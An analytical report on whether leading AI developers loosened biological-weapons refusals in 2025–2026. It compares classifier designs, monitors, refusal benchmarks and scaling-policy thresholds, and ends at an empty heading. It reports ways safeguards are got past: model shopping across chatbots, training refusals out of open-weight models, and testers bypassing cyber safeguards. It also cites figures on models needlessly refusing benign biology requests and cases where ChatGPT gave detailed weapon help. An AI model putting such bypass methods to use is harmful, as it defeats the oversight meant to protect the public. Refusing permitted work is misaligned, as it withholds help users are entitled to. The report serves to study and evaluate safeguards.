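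A week after the update, Anthropic disclosed a failure in its earlier safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers meant to stop help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 until April 2026. This did not loosen the safeguards for general users. But Anthropic did not report the failure publicly until four months after it ended, so a mistake in the public filter could also go unreported for some time.

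The update still looks more like an attempt to make the filter more accurate than to loosen it, mainly because drug developers gained nothing from it. They would have been an obvious group to start with if Anthropic had been relaxing the filter to win business, since they have a strong commercial reason to want the model and the filter stopped them from using it for their main work. Anthropic kept virology, toxicology and molecular design behind the filter and acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology. This evidence is indirect, and weaker than a test that sent the same dangerous prompts to Fable 5 before and after the change.

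### Fable 5.1 keeps the biology filter

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September 2026 with the same biology safeguards as Fable 5 but looser cybersecurity safeguards. General users could now use it to look for flaws in software, which Fable 5's filter had blocked, but they still couldn't use it to write code that exploits them. This change and a more precise classifier together cut interruptions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, by about 60% per session.

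The cybersecurity change comes much closer to loosening than anything Anthropic did in biology, because it allowed a type of work that the company had deliberately blocked. Anthropic made both decisions for the same release, so a general shift towards caution or permissiveness can't explain the difference. Part of the reason is probably that weaker models can already find many software flaws, so a block on Fable 5.1 would have hindered defenders without depriving attackers of much. Programmers are also among Anthropic's most important customers.

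Anthropic kept the filter but changed where it sent blocked biology requests, from Opus 4.8 at launch to Opus 5, a stronger model, by August. The fallback protects the public only to the extent that the second model is less useful to an attacker than the first or refuses the request itself, and on some measures the two models are close. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports virology troubleshooting test scores of 0.55 for Opus 5, 0.59 for Mythos 5 and 0.58 for Mythos 5.1, compared with an average of 0.22 for human experts.

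That test measures knowledge, and the stronger models may have a larger lead on long projects with many steps. But the older classes of model may be the weaker part of Anthropic's defences. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* covers misuse the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, and all but one of the cases involved only Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. Fable 5 was available for only about two months of that period, so its near-absence from the cases doesn't prove that its filter works.

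### What the scaling policy requires

The Responsible Scaling Policy commits Anthropic to test its models against thresholds for catastrophic risk and to publish what it finds. Two of the thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons.

A model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known type of weapon capable of catastrophic damage. A similar concern led to ASL-3 in 2025. Anthropic isn't sure that its models have this ability but treats them as if they do. It therefore runs real-time classifiers, controls who can be exempt from them, pays outsiders to find weaknesses, prepares rapid responses to jailbreaks and guards the model against theft. It rates the remaining risk as low but not negligible. The system card doesn't set a minimum refusal rate for the classifiers.

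The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns new weapons. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise need. Anthropic concluded, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 does not reach this threshold.

The evidence was mixed. Biology experts who tried to misuse the model under controlled conditions rated its help on a scale from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, which meant the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. In a defensive exercise, teams had 16 hours to plan, with the model's help, how to protect a crop against an engineered disease. Teams with plant-disease specialists did only slightly better than teams with general microbiologists, and the graders could not reliably tell the two groups' plans apart. Seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been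 impossible without the model.

If generalists with Mythos 5.1 can nearly match specialists, the model is already replacing some scarce expertise. Anthropic gave more weight to the model's failures. Mythos 5.1 rarely produced new ideas, reassured users about practical obstacles until they challenged it, and made errors that only people with expertise tended to catch. The exercise was also small and covered a single problem in plant disease.

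Anthropic applied the broad block on dual-use biology even though it had judged the model to be below CB-2. The system card presents the block as a choice Anthropic made because of the model's advanced abilities. So the safeguard that has caused most of the complaints appears to go beyond what the policy required, and Anthropic could probably narrow it without declaring that any threshold had changed. One good reason to keep the broad block is that the CB-2 judgement might be wrong.

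### Fable 5.2

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the general version as having strong biology safeguards and directs biomedical organisations to apply for Mythos. The effect of those safeguards is now hard to detect for most customers, though someone designing a drug would notice it far more. Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2 on a benchmark of scientific research tasks, and attributes such gaps to the tasks where Fable's safeguards step in.

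Anthropic again decided that its model was below CB-2. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the evidence in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) and agreed, but described such close decisions as "a function of vibes". The scores rise with each model, and Anthropic decides whether they have risen enough to cross the threshold. In one exercise, graders estimated that teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their plans without Mythos 5.2. The equivalent figure for Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. But no plan so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz wants Anthropic to state what result would cross the threshold, and doubts that its current methods would give warning before a model became truly dangerous.

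Anthropic can also change the threshold itself. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for new biological and chemical weapons among the policy changes since the previous report. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that helps govern the company, can request an external review of these reports. It had not done so for the August report, and Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), urged it to request one for the next.

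## OpenAI: stronger filters and pressure to say no less often

OpenAI added layers of protection around its models while trying to make the models themselves refuse less. Unlike Anthropic, whose disputed update narrowed a filter it had knowingly made too wide, OpenAI never put most of biology behind a filter. The best evidence that any leading company loosened its refusals comes from OpenAI. It includes GPT-5.5's lower refusal rate on retesting, a newspaper investigation, and OpenAI's own figures, which show slightly more unsafe answers. Together, these suggest that refusals fell slightly for dual-use requests and much more for harmless ones.

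### The "High" rating in summer 2025

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds for biological capability. A model has "High" capability if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm with a known biological threat. It has "Critical" capability if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could engineer one from start to finish without human help. The High threshold is close to Anthropic's CB-1.

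In June 2025 OpenAI warned that its models were approaching the High threshold. Fortune (2025) reported that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, expected some successors of the o3 model to reach it. A month later OpenAI applied the High rating to ChatGPT agent, a version of the chatbot that could browse websites, run code and carry out long tasks.

The test results behind that decision were mixed. According to Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*, the agent got four out of ten questions right on a very hard biology test, compared with 1.5 for o3. On several other tests, it did about as well as o3. Experts who examined the agent thought it had the most potential to help people with laboratory experience, although the High threshold concerns help to novices.

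In August OpenAI gave the same rating to the reasoning version of GPT-5. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had no definitive evidence the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but was taking a precautionary approach. Anthropic had used similar reasoning for Claude Opus 4 in May. A company that wanted to avoid the cost of safeguards could have cited the lack of proof and waited. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that also works on biological threats, called the rating of ChatGPT agent a significant step.

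The rating led to safeguards on the agent. Fortune (2025) listed them as refusals of prompts that might help someone make a bioweapon, blocks on risky content, expert review of flagged requests, faster responses to problems, and monitoring for misuse. However, OpenAI's framework allowed it to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

### Answering the safe part of a question

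With GPT-5, OpenAI also changed how it trained its models to handle forbidden subjects. In ordinary refusal training, a model learns which requests to answer and which to decline. This works badly for dual-use requests because the model can't identify who is asking.

OpenAI's newer method, safe-completion, focuses on the safety of the answer rather than the request. The model learns to be as helpful as it can without including anything the company's policy forbids. Suppose a student asks how manufacturers grow a dangerous virus for a vaccine. A model trained only to refuse might decline the whole question. A model trained with safe-completion might explain why manufacturers need the virus, how a weakened strain protects people and why regulators supervise the work, but leave out the laboratory steps.

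This can make a model both safer and more useful. The student learns something, and a would-be attacker gets nothing that a textbook wouldn't provide. But the model now has to judge, sentence by sentence, where a general explanation becomes usable help. Unlike a flat refusal, a cautious answer can reveal too much, especially when the user asks a series of follow-up questions.

Safe-completion also makes refusal rates harder to interpret, because BioTIER counts a partial answer as an answer. If a model explains the background but withholds the dangerous steps, BioTIER's grading models might count the response as an answer even though it contained nothing harmful. They might also count it as a refusal even though the background alone was more than a general user should get. So a company's refusal rate could fall after it switched from flat refusals to safe-completion, without anyone being less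 safe.

Refusals also complicate OpenAI's capability tests. On a multiple-choice test of practical laboratory knowledge, GPT-5.4 scored 65% when OpenAI counted refusals and safe-completions as wrong answers, and 83.8% when it counted them as right. GPT-5.4 therefore withheld a full answer on nearly a fifth of the questions, and an evaluator who counted those replies as wrong would have underestimated what the model knew.

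Safe-completion probably doesn't explain all of GPT-5.5's decline on BioTIER. GPT-5 already used the method, and it refused almost exactly the same share of the dangerous prompts as o3, which predated it. GPT-5.5's score also fell between May and July although the model's name did not change, so a change in the surrounding filter is a more natural explanation than a new training method.

### The Wall Street Journal's investigation

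On 25 July 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons since the previous summer, and that some had received detailed help. The newspaper's sources included current and former employees of OpenAI and other AI companies (Pearl, 2026, *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*). Experts in biology and terrorism later reviewed the exchanges and judged some of the answers "deadly accurate", in the *Journal*'s words. Employees thought someone with high school biology could have followed some of them.

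The report is serious evidence that OpenAI's safeguards failed, but weaker evidence that they loosened. OpenAI told the *Journal* that most of the requests concerned poisons, many of which could kill one person but not cause the large-scale harm that the High threshold is aimed at. Lee Won-ji (2026), in a Korean-language account for the newspaper *Electronic Times*, adds that not everyone who asked got a detailed answer, that the number who did is not public, and that some users may only have been testing the chatbot. Without that number and an equivalent one for the year before, nobody can say whether ChatGPT had become more willing to help. The models had certainly become more capable of helping. OpenAI's staff had a low opinion of ChatGPT's biology answers when it launched in 2022, so a failure to refuse mattered less then.

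OpenAI found these users and suspended their accounts, but some of them had already received detailed answers. OpenAI didn't report the users to the authorities. It told the *Journal* that it refers cases to law enforcement when it judges them to be credible, real-world dangers.

The claim most relevant to commercial pressure comes from The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, which says OpenAI executives reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't say "no" too often because this would block health researchers. That is a respectable reason, but a company worried about losing customers would also give it. The instruction fits well with the introduction of safe-completion, which lets a model offer something instead of refusing, but it doesn't establish that anyone ordered staff to let dangerous answers through.

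OpenAI replied that it designs its models to refuse harmful requests, tests them before release, and can identify and disrupt attempts to obtain harmful biological information. According to Lee, it has strengthened the safeguards involved since the exchanges took place.

### What did OpenAI downgrade?

The *Journal* also reported that OpenAI lowered GPT-5's risk rating in autumn 2025, even though employees had kept finding problematic answers after the model's release. The Decoder's account doesn't specify which rating OpenAI lowered, so it's unclear whether the company relaxed its standards.

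In July 2026, OpenAI rated all three of its more capable GPT-5.6 models High. Its framework required biology safeguards for that capability rating, and withdrawing the rating would have removed the requirement. In spring 2026, GPT-5 still refused about as many of BioTIER's dangerous prompts as o3 did, so if OpenAI had removed GPT-5's safeguards in the autumn, it must have restored them by then.

OpenAI may instead have lowered its internal estimate of the risk remaining after safeguards. Its framework treats a model's ability to cause harm separately from whether safeguards reduce the risk enough, so OpenAI could lower that estimate while still calling the model highly capable. This reading fits the later record better, though no published document confirms it. Lowering the estimate while staff were finding dangerous answers would still be troubling, because it would suggest that OpenAI trusted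 its filters more than the evidence justified.

According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says that the team remains. A reorganisation wouldn't immediately change what ChatGPT refuses, but it could affect who has the standing to object when a product team wants fewer refusals.

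### The layers around GPT-5.6

OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 on 26 June 2026 to a small group of trusted partners, a restriction it says the US government requested. General release followed on 9 July. The family has three models: Sol, the most capable; Terra, a cheaper alternative; and Luna, the fastest and cheapest.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains the reasoning behind the safeguards. The company expects a dangerous user to need repeated, tailored help with laboratory problems, so it worries less about one harmful answer than about a long series of them. Frequent refusals or a ban would interrupt such a user even if the safeguards missed a few answers. This reasoning is sensible for a long project, but the safeguards offer less protection where a single harmful answer would be enough, as might be true of some poisons.

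The first layer is the model's own training. The second, new with GPT-5.6, is a set of activation classifiers. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and uses them to choose each next word. Certain patterns in these numbers tend to appear when the model is processing a particular subject. An activation classifier is trained to recognise the patterns that come before harmful content, so it can flag an answer while the model is still writing it.

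When it does so in ChatGPT, the text stops appearing on the user's screen while a separate check decides whether the content is harmful. If it is, the system blocks the rest of the answer, and if not, the text resumes. A harmless question about viruses might therefore be answered after a short pause, whereas a cruder filter would have blocked it. OpenAI has to train these classifiers separately for each model because different models produce different patterns. It trained them for Sol and Terra but not for Luna, although it also rates Luna High.

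A two-stage monitor covers all three models. First, fast classifiers check whether a conversation touches on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower reasoning system compares the response with OpenAI's written threat categories and blocks it if the risk is high. This saves computing power because the slower check runs on only a fraction of conversations. The forbidden material includes some dual-use work, such as help troubleshooting an experiment on a respiratory virus.

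If an account repeatedly sets off the monitors, OpenAI can take steps short of a ban, such as stricter blocking or restricted access to advanced biology. Vetted organisations can apply for lighter restrictions. In April 2026 OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind, which the company's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes as a reasoning model for biological research.

OpenAI tested the monitor on difficult examples that experts had checked. The monitor flagged 94.8% of the biology cases it should have flagged, a measure known as recall. In a separate exercise on possible new threats, recall was 93.5% on the most important prompts. OpenAI reports less about how well the biology filter withstands deliberate attempts to defeat it. The company's largest automated search for weaknesses used more than 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips, but it measured the results on cybersecurity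 tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute found ways around the cybersecurity safeguards in every round of its testing, often within hours. The biology filter shares much of its design with those safeguards, though that doesn't prove it is equally weak.

On 6 August OpenAI replaced the default model for free users (OpenAI, *GPT-5.6 — August Updates*, 2026). It rated the August versions of Sol and Luna High in biology and applied the July safeguards to them. So OpenAI was still using the High rating a year after the decision on ChatGPT agent, including for a release meant for its largest group of users.

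### OpenAI's own refusal figures

The GPT-5.6 system card also contains the most direct evidence of loosening that any leading company has published. OpenAI tested several of its models on the same kinds of biology prompt with the filters switched off, so the results reflect the models' own training. The table converts OpenAI's scores to failure rates.

| Model | Unsafe answers to severe requests | Unsafe answers to dual-use requests | Needless refusals of benign requests |
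|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 10.0% | 7.9% | 15.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 3.9% | 4.5% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 4.2% | 7.4% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.7% | 8.9% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 5.0% | 8.9% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 5.4% | 7.4% | 1.1% |

GPT-5.4 was the most cautious of these models, and it refused three in ten of the benign requests. GPT-5.6 Sol refused almost none of them. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the rate of unsafe answers roughly doubled for dual-use requests and rose by nearly half for severe ones. OpenAI describes the change from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 as a slight safety regression, alongside a meaningful reduction in over-refusal.

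Here OpenAI judged its models by its own policy, and the newer ones gave more answers that they should have withheld. BioTIER's refusal rates, by contrast, can fall because a company disagrees with SecureBio about what is dangerous. OpenAI's result meets the definition of loosening at the level of the model.

The loosening is small, though, and depends on which earlier model Sol is compared with. Compared with GPT-5.2, Sol gives far fewer unsafe answers to severe requests and only slightly more to dual-use ones, and it hardly ever refuses a benign request. GPT-5.4 looks like an overcorrection that OpenAI later reversed, keeping most of the safety gain on severe requests but none of it on dual-use ones. The table gives no sample sizes, so the difference of 1.5 percentage points between GPT-5.5 and Sol could be partly due to chance.

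The needless refusals also show why OpenAI's managers might have pressed for change. GPT-5.4 answered more than 98% of BioTIER's benign prompts, so its over-refusal looked trivial on that test. OpenAI's benign prompts involve advanced but low-risk biology, closer to what a working scientist would ask. The reported instruction not to say "no" too often would have been a reasonable response to a model that refused 30% of such requests, though the test was designed to be hard.

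The surrounding filters should catch many of the extra unsafe answers. If the monitor missed 5.2% of harmful cases and its mistakes were independent of the model's, only 0.057 × 0.052, or about 0.3%, of severe requests would get past both. OpenAI trains the two layers separately to make their mistakes less alike. But a question that seems innocent enough to get past the model will often get past the monitor too, so the true figure is probably higher. The monitor performed about as well as GPT-5.5's, so OpenAI's results show no clear improvement in the monitor to offset the model's decline.

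### SecureBio's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

Before Sol's release, SecureBio tested what the model could do with OpenAI's filters switched off. Sol scored higher than every human expert on each of four tests of biological knowledge, and higher than any earlier model on three of them. The biggest gain came on questions that only a handful of specialists in the world could answer, where it scored 68%, about nine percentage points above GPT-5.5. It also reproduced published biological AI tools from their papers, recovering 82% of the original performance on average.

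SecureBio's scientists found that a version without learned refusals gave meaningful help even to experts, although the experts still had to supply judgement and perspective. OpenAI's tests gave more mixed results. Sol beat strong human experts at troubleshooting virology experiments but did worse than them on errors in published laboratory methods. It also stayed below OpenAI's provisional warning levels on three tests of biological design.

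The launch version still refused some tasks without help from outside filters. It turned down the highest-level planning steps in a protein-design exercise. It also refused outright to help get genetic sequences past the safety checks that DNA suppliers run, a task on which the version without learned refusals set a record. In tests, GPT-5.5 likewise refused every explicit request, so OpenAI's flagship models kept refusing when the harmful purpose was plain.

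After the limited release in June, SecureBio tested the safeguards with BioTIER. Sol answered 99% of the safe prompts and refused 66% of the high-risk ones, while the best models refuse more than 90%. GPT-5 had answered about 27% of the dangerous prompts in the spring. Sol answered 34%, and its answers showed considerably more expertise. SecureBio doesn't specify in its summary whether "high-risk" includes the dual-use prompts, as BioTIER's headline rate does. If it covers only the most restricted tier, the comparison makes Sol look safer than it should.

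OpenAI's monitor has 95% recall, yet the model answers a third of the dangerous prompts, probably because the two tests use different standards. OpenAI measures how often it catches what its own policy forbids, while SecureBio's specialists decided for themselves what a general user shouldn't get. OpenAI probably means to allow many of the answers that SecureBio counts as failures, either in full or as safe-completions. Such answers don't show that OpenAI has loosened its rules, but they are no safer for the public. Grading quirks also can't easily explain the gap of nearly 30 points between Sol and the strictest Claude models.

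### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, two months before its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the rate of safe completions as its main measure of how models handle difficult requests, which confirms how far the company has moved away from counting refusals. By that measure, Astra did at least as well as Sol in every safety category tested. It also refused fewer harmless requests and added fewer judgemental warnings. These results cover many kinds of harmful request, so they don't show whether OpenAI reversed the slight regression on biology.

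To test Astra against determined misuse, OpenAI assembled a fixed set of adversarial prompts on biology, violence and cybersecurity, half of them from an attacking system that it hadn't used in training. Without any outside filters, Astra refused far more of them than GPT-5.5 or Sol. OpenAI had chosen the prompts because they worked on earlier models, which exaggerates the improvement. But Astra also held up better against attackers that could change their approach over several turns and were quite different from the ones it had trained against.

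OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). This lets OpenAI refuse most people less often while staying stricter with those whose earlier questions looked suspicious. It works only if OpenAI flags the right people, and a patient attacker could open a new account.

It also makes outside testing harder. An evaluator who sends hundreds of dangerous prompts from one account looks much like the user OpenAI wants to stop. If the system flags that account, the test will record more refusals than an ordinary user would get when asking the same question for the first time.

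## Competitors with weaker safeguards: Google, xAI and the open-weight developers

OpenAI and Anthropic have not clearly cited rivals with weaker safeguards as a reason to refuse less, or clearly moved towards those rivals' refusal rates, as we would expect if competition were weakening their safeguards. OpenAI's newer models did give slightly more unsafe answers at a time when anyone could download a model that answered nearly all of BioTIER's dangerous prompts. But Google became stricter in 2026, and xAI's Grok refused more than OpenAI's flagship when SecureBio first tested them. The argument that competition weakens safeguards is stronger for open-weight developers, who judge the safety of their models partly by comparing them with one another.

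### Google: vague reports, then a stricter filter

Until May 2025, AI companies said that their models had no dangerous biological capabilities. About three months later, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all said that their strongest models might have them, and that safeguards would prevent misuse. Stein-Perlman (2025) compared the four companies' disclosures in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*. Anthropic and OpenAI outlined their classifiers and published decent evidence that these were hard to defeat. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, released that August, contained almost no information about safeguards and didn't specify that Google used classifiers to block harmful answers.

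Anthropic announced its filter first, and three competitors followed within months, at least on paper. Although Google's report was thin, this order of events doesn't look like a race to the bottom.

Google later placed Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro below its Critical Capability Level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but Gemini 3 Pro reached a lower alert threshold. According to Marshall and colleagues, Google applied precautionary safeguards to both models. In May 2026, three months after Gemini 3.1 Pro's release, Google's surrounding system blocked none of BioTIER's prompts. Google may have been relying on the model's own training, or on monitoring that doesn't interrupt an answer. The stricter filter that raised the model's refusal rate was in place by July.

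Google's motive is unknown, but it tightened its filter when OpenAI's newest flagship was refusing less than before. Google's model still answered almost all of the benign prompts, so even a company that cared only about keeping customers could have made the same change.

### xAI: from undocumented filters to a high score, then a fall

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and waited until August to announce that the model might have dangerous capabilities and needed safeguards. It said it had added filters against biological and chemical weapons abuse, but not what the filters were or how well they worked. It also reported that even without them the model answered none of its harmful test requests by default, and 1% when testers tried to get around its training. Stein-Perlman doubted these claims because Grok 4 didn't refuse direct requests about making a nerve agent, though xAI might have kept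 its safeguards narrow on purpose.

xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), published that September, used the same refusal test as the Grok 4 card. The test covers twelve kinds of serious crime, from drug production to hacking, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together make up only one of them. A model could do well on a test like this and still answer many dangerous biology questions.

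In the more informative BioTIER results from spring 2026, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning refused 77.3% of the dangerous prompts and Grok 4.20 refused slightly more. Both refused more than any OpenAI model. They also refused a different mix of questions than models with similar overall rates did, so xAI probably didn't just copy another company's idea of what to block. Grok 4.20's refusal rate fell in July but stayed well above GPT-5.5's.

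Competition alone doesn't easily explain these changes, because the four companies faced the same permissive rivals but their refusal rates didn't move together between May and July. The differences must come largely from decisions or mistakes inside each company.

An attacker can exploit these differences, though, by taking a question that one chatbot refuses to another, which Marshall and colleagues call "model shopping". They found that about 60% of the dangerous prompts in July got an answer from at least one of the four retested models. Combining GPT-5.5 with Grok 4.20 and Gemini 3.1 Pro increased the number of answered prompts by 9.3% over GPT-5.5 alone. Adding Claude Opus 4.8 did not increase it further, because every dangerous prompt it answered was also answered by another model.

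### Why downloadable models lose their refusals

A user would gain little by trying one closed model after another, because DeepSeek-V3.1, which anyone can download, answered 379 of the 398 dangerous prompts. Adding five more permissive models raised the total only to 388.

Other open-weight models were stricter, but not by much. GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused 33.4% of the dangerous prompts, more than any other open-weight model except OpenAI's two gpt-oss models. The newest Qwen models, from China's Alibaba, refused slightly fewer than GLM, while DeepSeek V4 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi models refused less than 30%. The newer Qwen and DeepSeek models refused more than the older ones in the same test, so the more permissive models weren't becoming more permissive either.

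All these figures describe the models as their developers released them. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't correct a mistake or suspend an account, and someone running a private copy can leave out any filters that hosting companies add.

The model's own refusals don't offer much more protection. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), OpenAI's researchers found that further training could remove gpt-oss's refusals without making it less capable. They therefore judged the danger of releasing gpt-oss by how much help it could give after they had removed its refusals and pushed its biological skills as high as they could.

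OpenAI found that this worst-case version of gpt-oss performed worse than o3, a closed model it had already judged to be below its High threshold for biology. It also reported that gpt-oss might offer a marginal increase in biological capability over open-weight models such as DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3.

Refusals are easy to remove, so keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model is a more durable safeguard. Marshall and colleagues recommend that developers remove the material in BioTIER's most restricted tier from training data. This suits open-weight models especially well, because retraining can't easily bring out knowledge the model never acquired. But an attacker who has the missing documents can still supply them to the model.

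Some developers also use licences to discourage users from removing safeguards. Nvidia ends a user's rights to one of its open models if the user removes the safety guardrails without replacing them, according to *Nvidia’s Open Salvo, OpenAI’s Amazon Deal, Grok Cuts Video Prices*. This gives a legitimate business a reason to keep the guardrails on, but it won't deter someone planning a biological attack, who is already risking far worse than a licence dispute.

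Developers could also decide model by model whether to release the weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a tiered system that would base this decision on demonstrated safety and the risks of the particular case. It criticises the habit of treating openness as a goal in itself, even when nobody has established the conditions under which it is safe.

### Beam: an open model that refuses more than most

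Reflection AI, a New York company, built its first open-weight model, Beam, to compete with Chinese ones. Forlini (2026) notes in *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* that the company already had deals with several US government agencies. Matt Marshall (2026) reports in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* that Reflection previewed Beam on 5 October 2026 and released the weights on 16 October, a day after Meta released a larger open model. The forecasting company FutureSearch adds that Reflection released Beam under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets people modify a model and use it commercially.

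In Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam refused 64.6% of BioTIER's dangerous prompts. That was the second-highest rate among 13 open models, behind Muse Glimmer at 77.1% and just ahead of gpt-oss-120B at 61.3%. None of the other ten refused more than 35.9%. Beam answered 97.2% of the benign prompts, slightly fewer than the others.

Reflection ran this test itself, and its figures aren't comparable with SecureBio's because it ran each prompt three times instead of ten and used different AI models as judges, including gpt-oss-120B itself. SecureBio measured 47.1% for gpt-oss-120B, 14 points lower than Reflection did. Reflection's results show that Beam refuses far more than most of the Chinese models it competes with, at least when the same judges grade them all, but Beam's 64.6% doesn't establish that it is as strict as GPT-5.5 was in May.

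So competing directly with permissive models didn't lower Reflection's refusal rate to theirs. But the company was clearly aware of the trade-off between skill and safety. It trained a version of Beam for each, then merged them. Safety training with rewards raised refusals of harmful requests by 8.3% and cut helpful answers to harmless ones by 10.5%. Merging then reversed part of the rise in refusals and most of the drop in helpful answers.

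Beam refused 67.3% of the dual-use prompts but only 62.9% of those in the most restricted tier, which should have been easier to recognise. Reflection recorded no refusals by Beam on a longer task with software tools, which tested whether a model would help get genetic sequences past DNA suppliers' safety checks. GPT-5.6 Sol had refused such a task outright.

Reflection filtered Beam's training data, but the steps it describes dealt mainly with duplicates, personal information and sexual content. It plans to add filters for individual harms in future models. Beam still scored 61% on a test of laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens, the highest of the 13 models, although four others came within about a point. SecureBio's reference score for human experts is 31%.

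Reflection judged whether the release was safe by asking if Beam would add materially to the risk from comparable open models. It recruited 20 people without scientific training and gave ten of them Beam and the other ten Kimi K3, a newer Moonshot model. They had five hours to plan, on paper only, how to reconstruct a historical pandemic virus. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. The Kimi group averaged 6.6 and the Beam group 0.4, but one person earned about 85% of the Kimi group's points.

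Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help, but the trial can't support that conclusion. It was very small, it had no group working without AI, and one untrained person using Kimi K3 scored 56. The trial does provide weak evidence that Beam is no worse than Kimi K3, the comparison Reflection cared about most.

Weaker rivals do lower the standard when developers judge a model's risk against similar models. Reflection rated Beam's biological risk "Limited", which under its policy means that Beam doesn't materially worsen the threat compared with similar open-weight models. If every developer uses that test, the baseline rises with each release. Ten successive models could each pass as an immaterial change by being only 5% more dangerous than the last, but the tenth would be 63% more dangerous than the original baseline. OpenAI partly avoided this problem with gpt-oss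 by also comparing the model with OpenAI's own High threshold.

### The clause that lets OpenAI respond to a weaker rival

OpenAI put a version of the competition argument into its rules for its closed models. Section 4.3 of its Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025, covers the case where another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" such a release, it writes, "then we could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require".

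The framework sets three conditions. OpenAI must judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must publicly acknowledge the change. It must also keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer", and share information to prove it, "in order to avoid a race to the bottom on safety".

Fortune (2025) reported that the idea drew criticism when OpenAI published the framework. The last condition is a weak limit, because OpenAI could easily be more protective than a rival with no safeguards. The first condition is a more serious limit, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met it.

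Google DeepMind and Anthropic had similar clauses when Stein-Perlman compared company policies in August 2025, and xAI had none.

| Company | What the policy allowed | What the company had to do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Adjusting required safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable ones | Confirm the facts, announce the change, stay safer than the rival and avoid a meaningful increase in risk |
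| Anthropic | Lowering required safeguards if a rival passes, or is about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent measures | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government for regulation |
| Google DeepMind | Making its adoption of safeguards depend on whether others adopt similar ones | Nothing specified in the clause |

Anthropic reasoned that if a rival had already created a serious danger, Anthropic's own models would add only a little to it. Google used the loosest wording, describing its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry that would protect society only if all relevant companies adopted them.

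It isn't clear whether any company has relied on one of these clauses for biology. OpenAI's would be the easiest to detect because it requires a public announcement. OpenAI doesn't seem to have used the clause in 2026. It kept applying its High safeguards to biology in the GPT-5.6 releases of July and August. In September it decided that its next flagship had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity and, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, needed stronger safeguards before release. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, says the new monitoring requires about 20% more computing.

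Rivals could also influence OpenAI in a less visible way. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough, under the framework it should consider "the baseline risk from other deployments", including what is publicly known about other companies' safeguards. A permissive rival could therefore make a marginal filter look acceptable, and OpenAI would not have to invoke the clause or make an announcement.

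The threshold itself is harder to shift. OpenAI defines High capability by how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. A powerful open-weight model released in 2026 doesn't change that baseline, so OpenAI can't argue that its own model is no longer dangerous because similar help is now free. Reflection's test allows that argument because it uses today's open models as the baseline.

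In 2026 OpenAI also published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It keeps the 2021 baseline and has no clause about rivals. It commits OpenAI to withhold a model whose remaining risk is too high until further safeguards reduce that risk. Using the Preparedness Framework's clause about rivals wouldn't in itself release OpenAI from this commitment. That clause may not last, since OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August.

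### Are strict refusals pointless?

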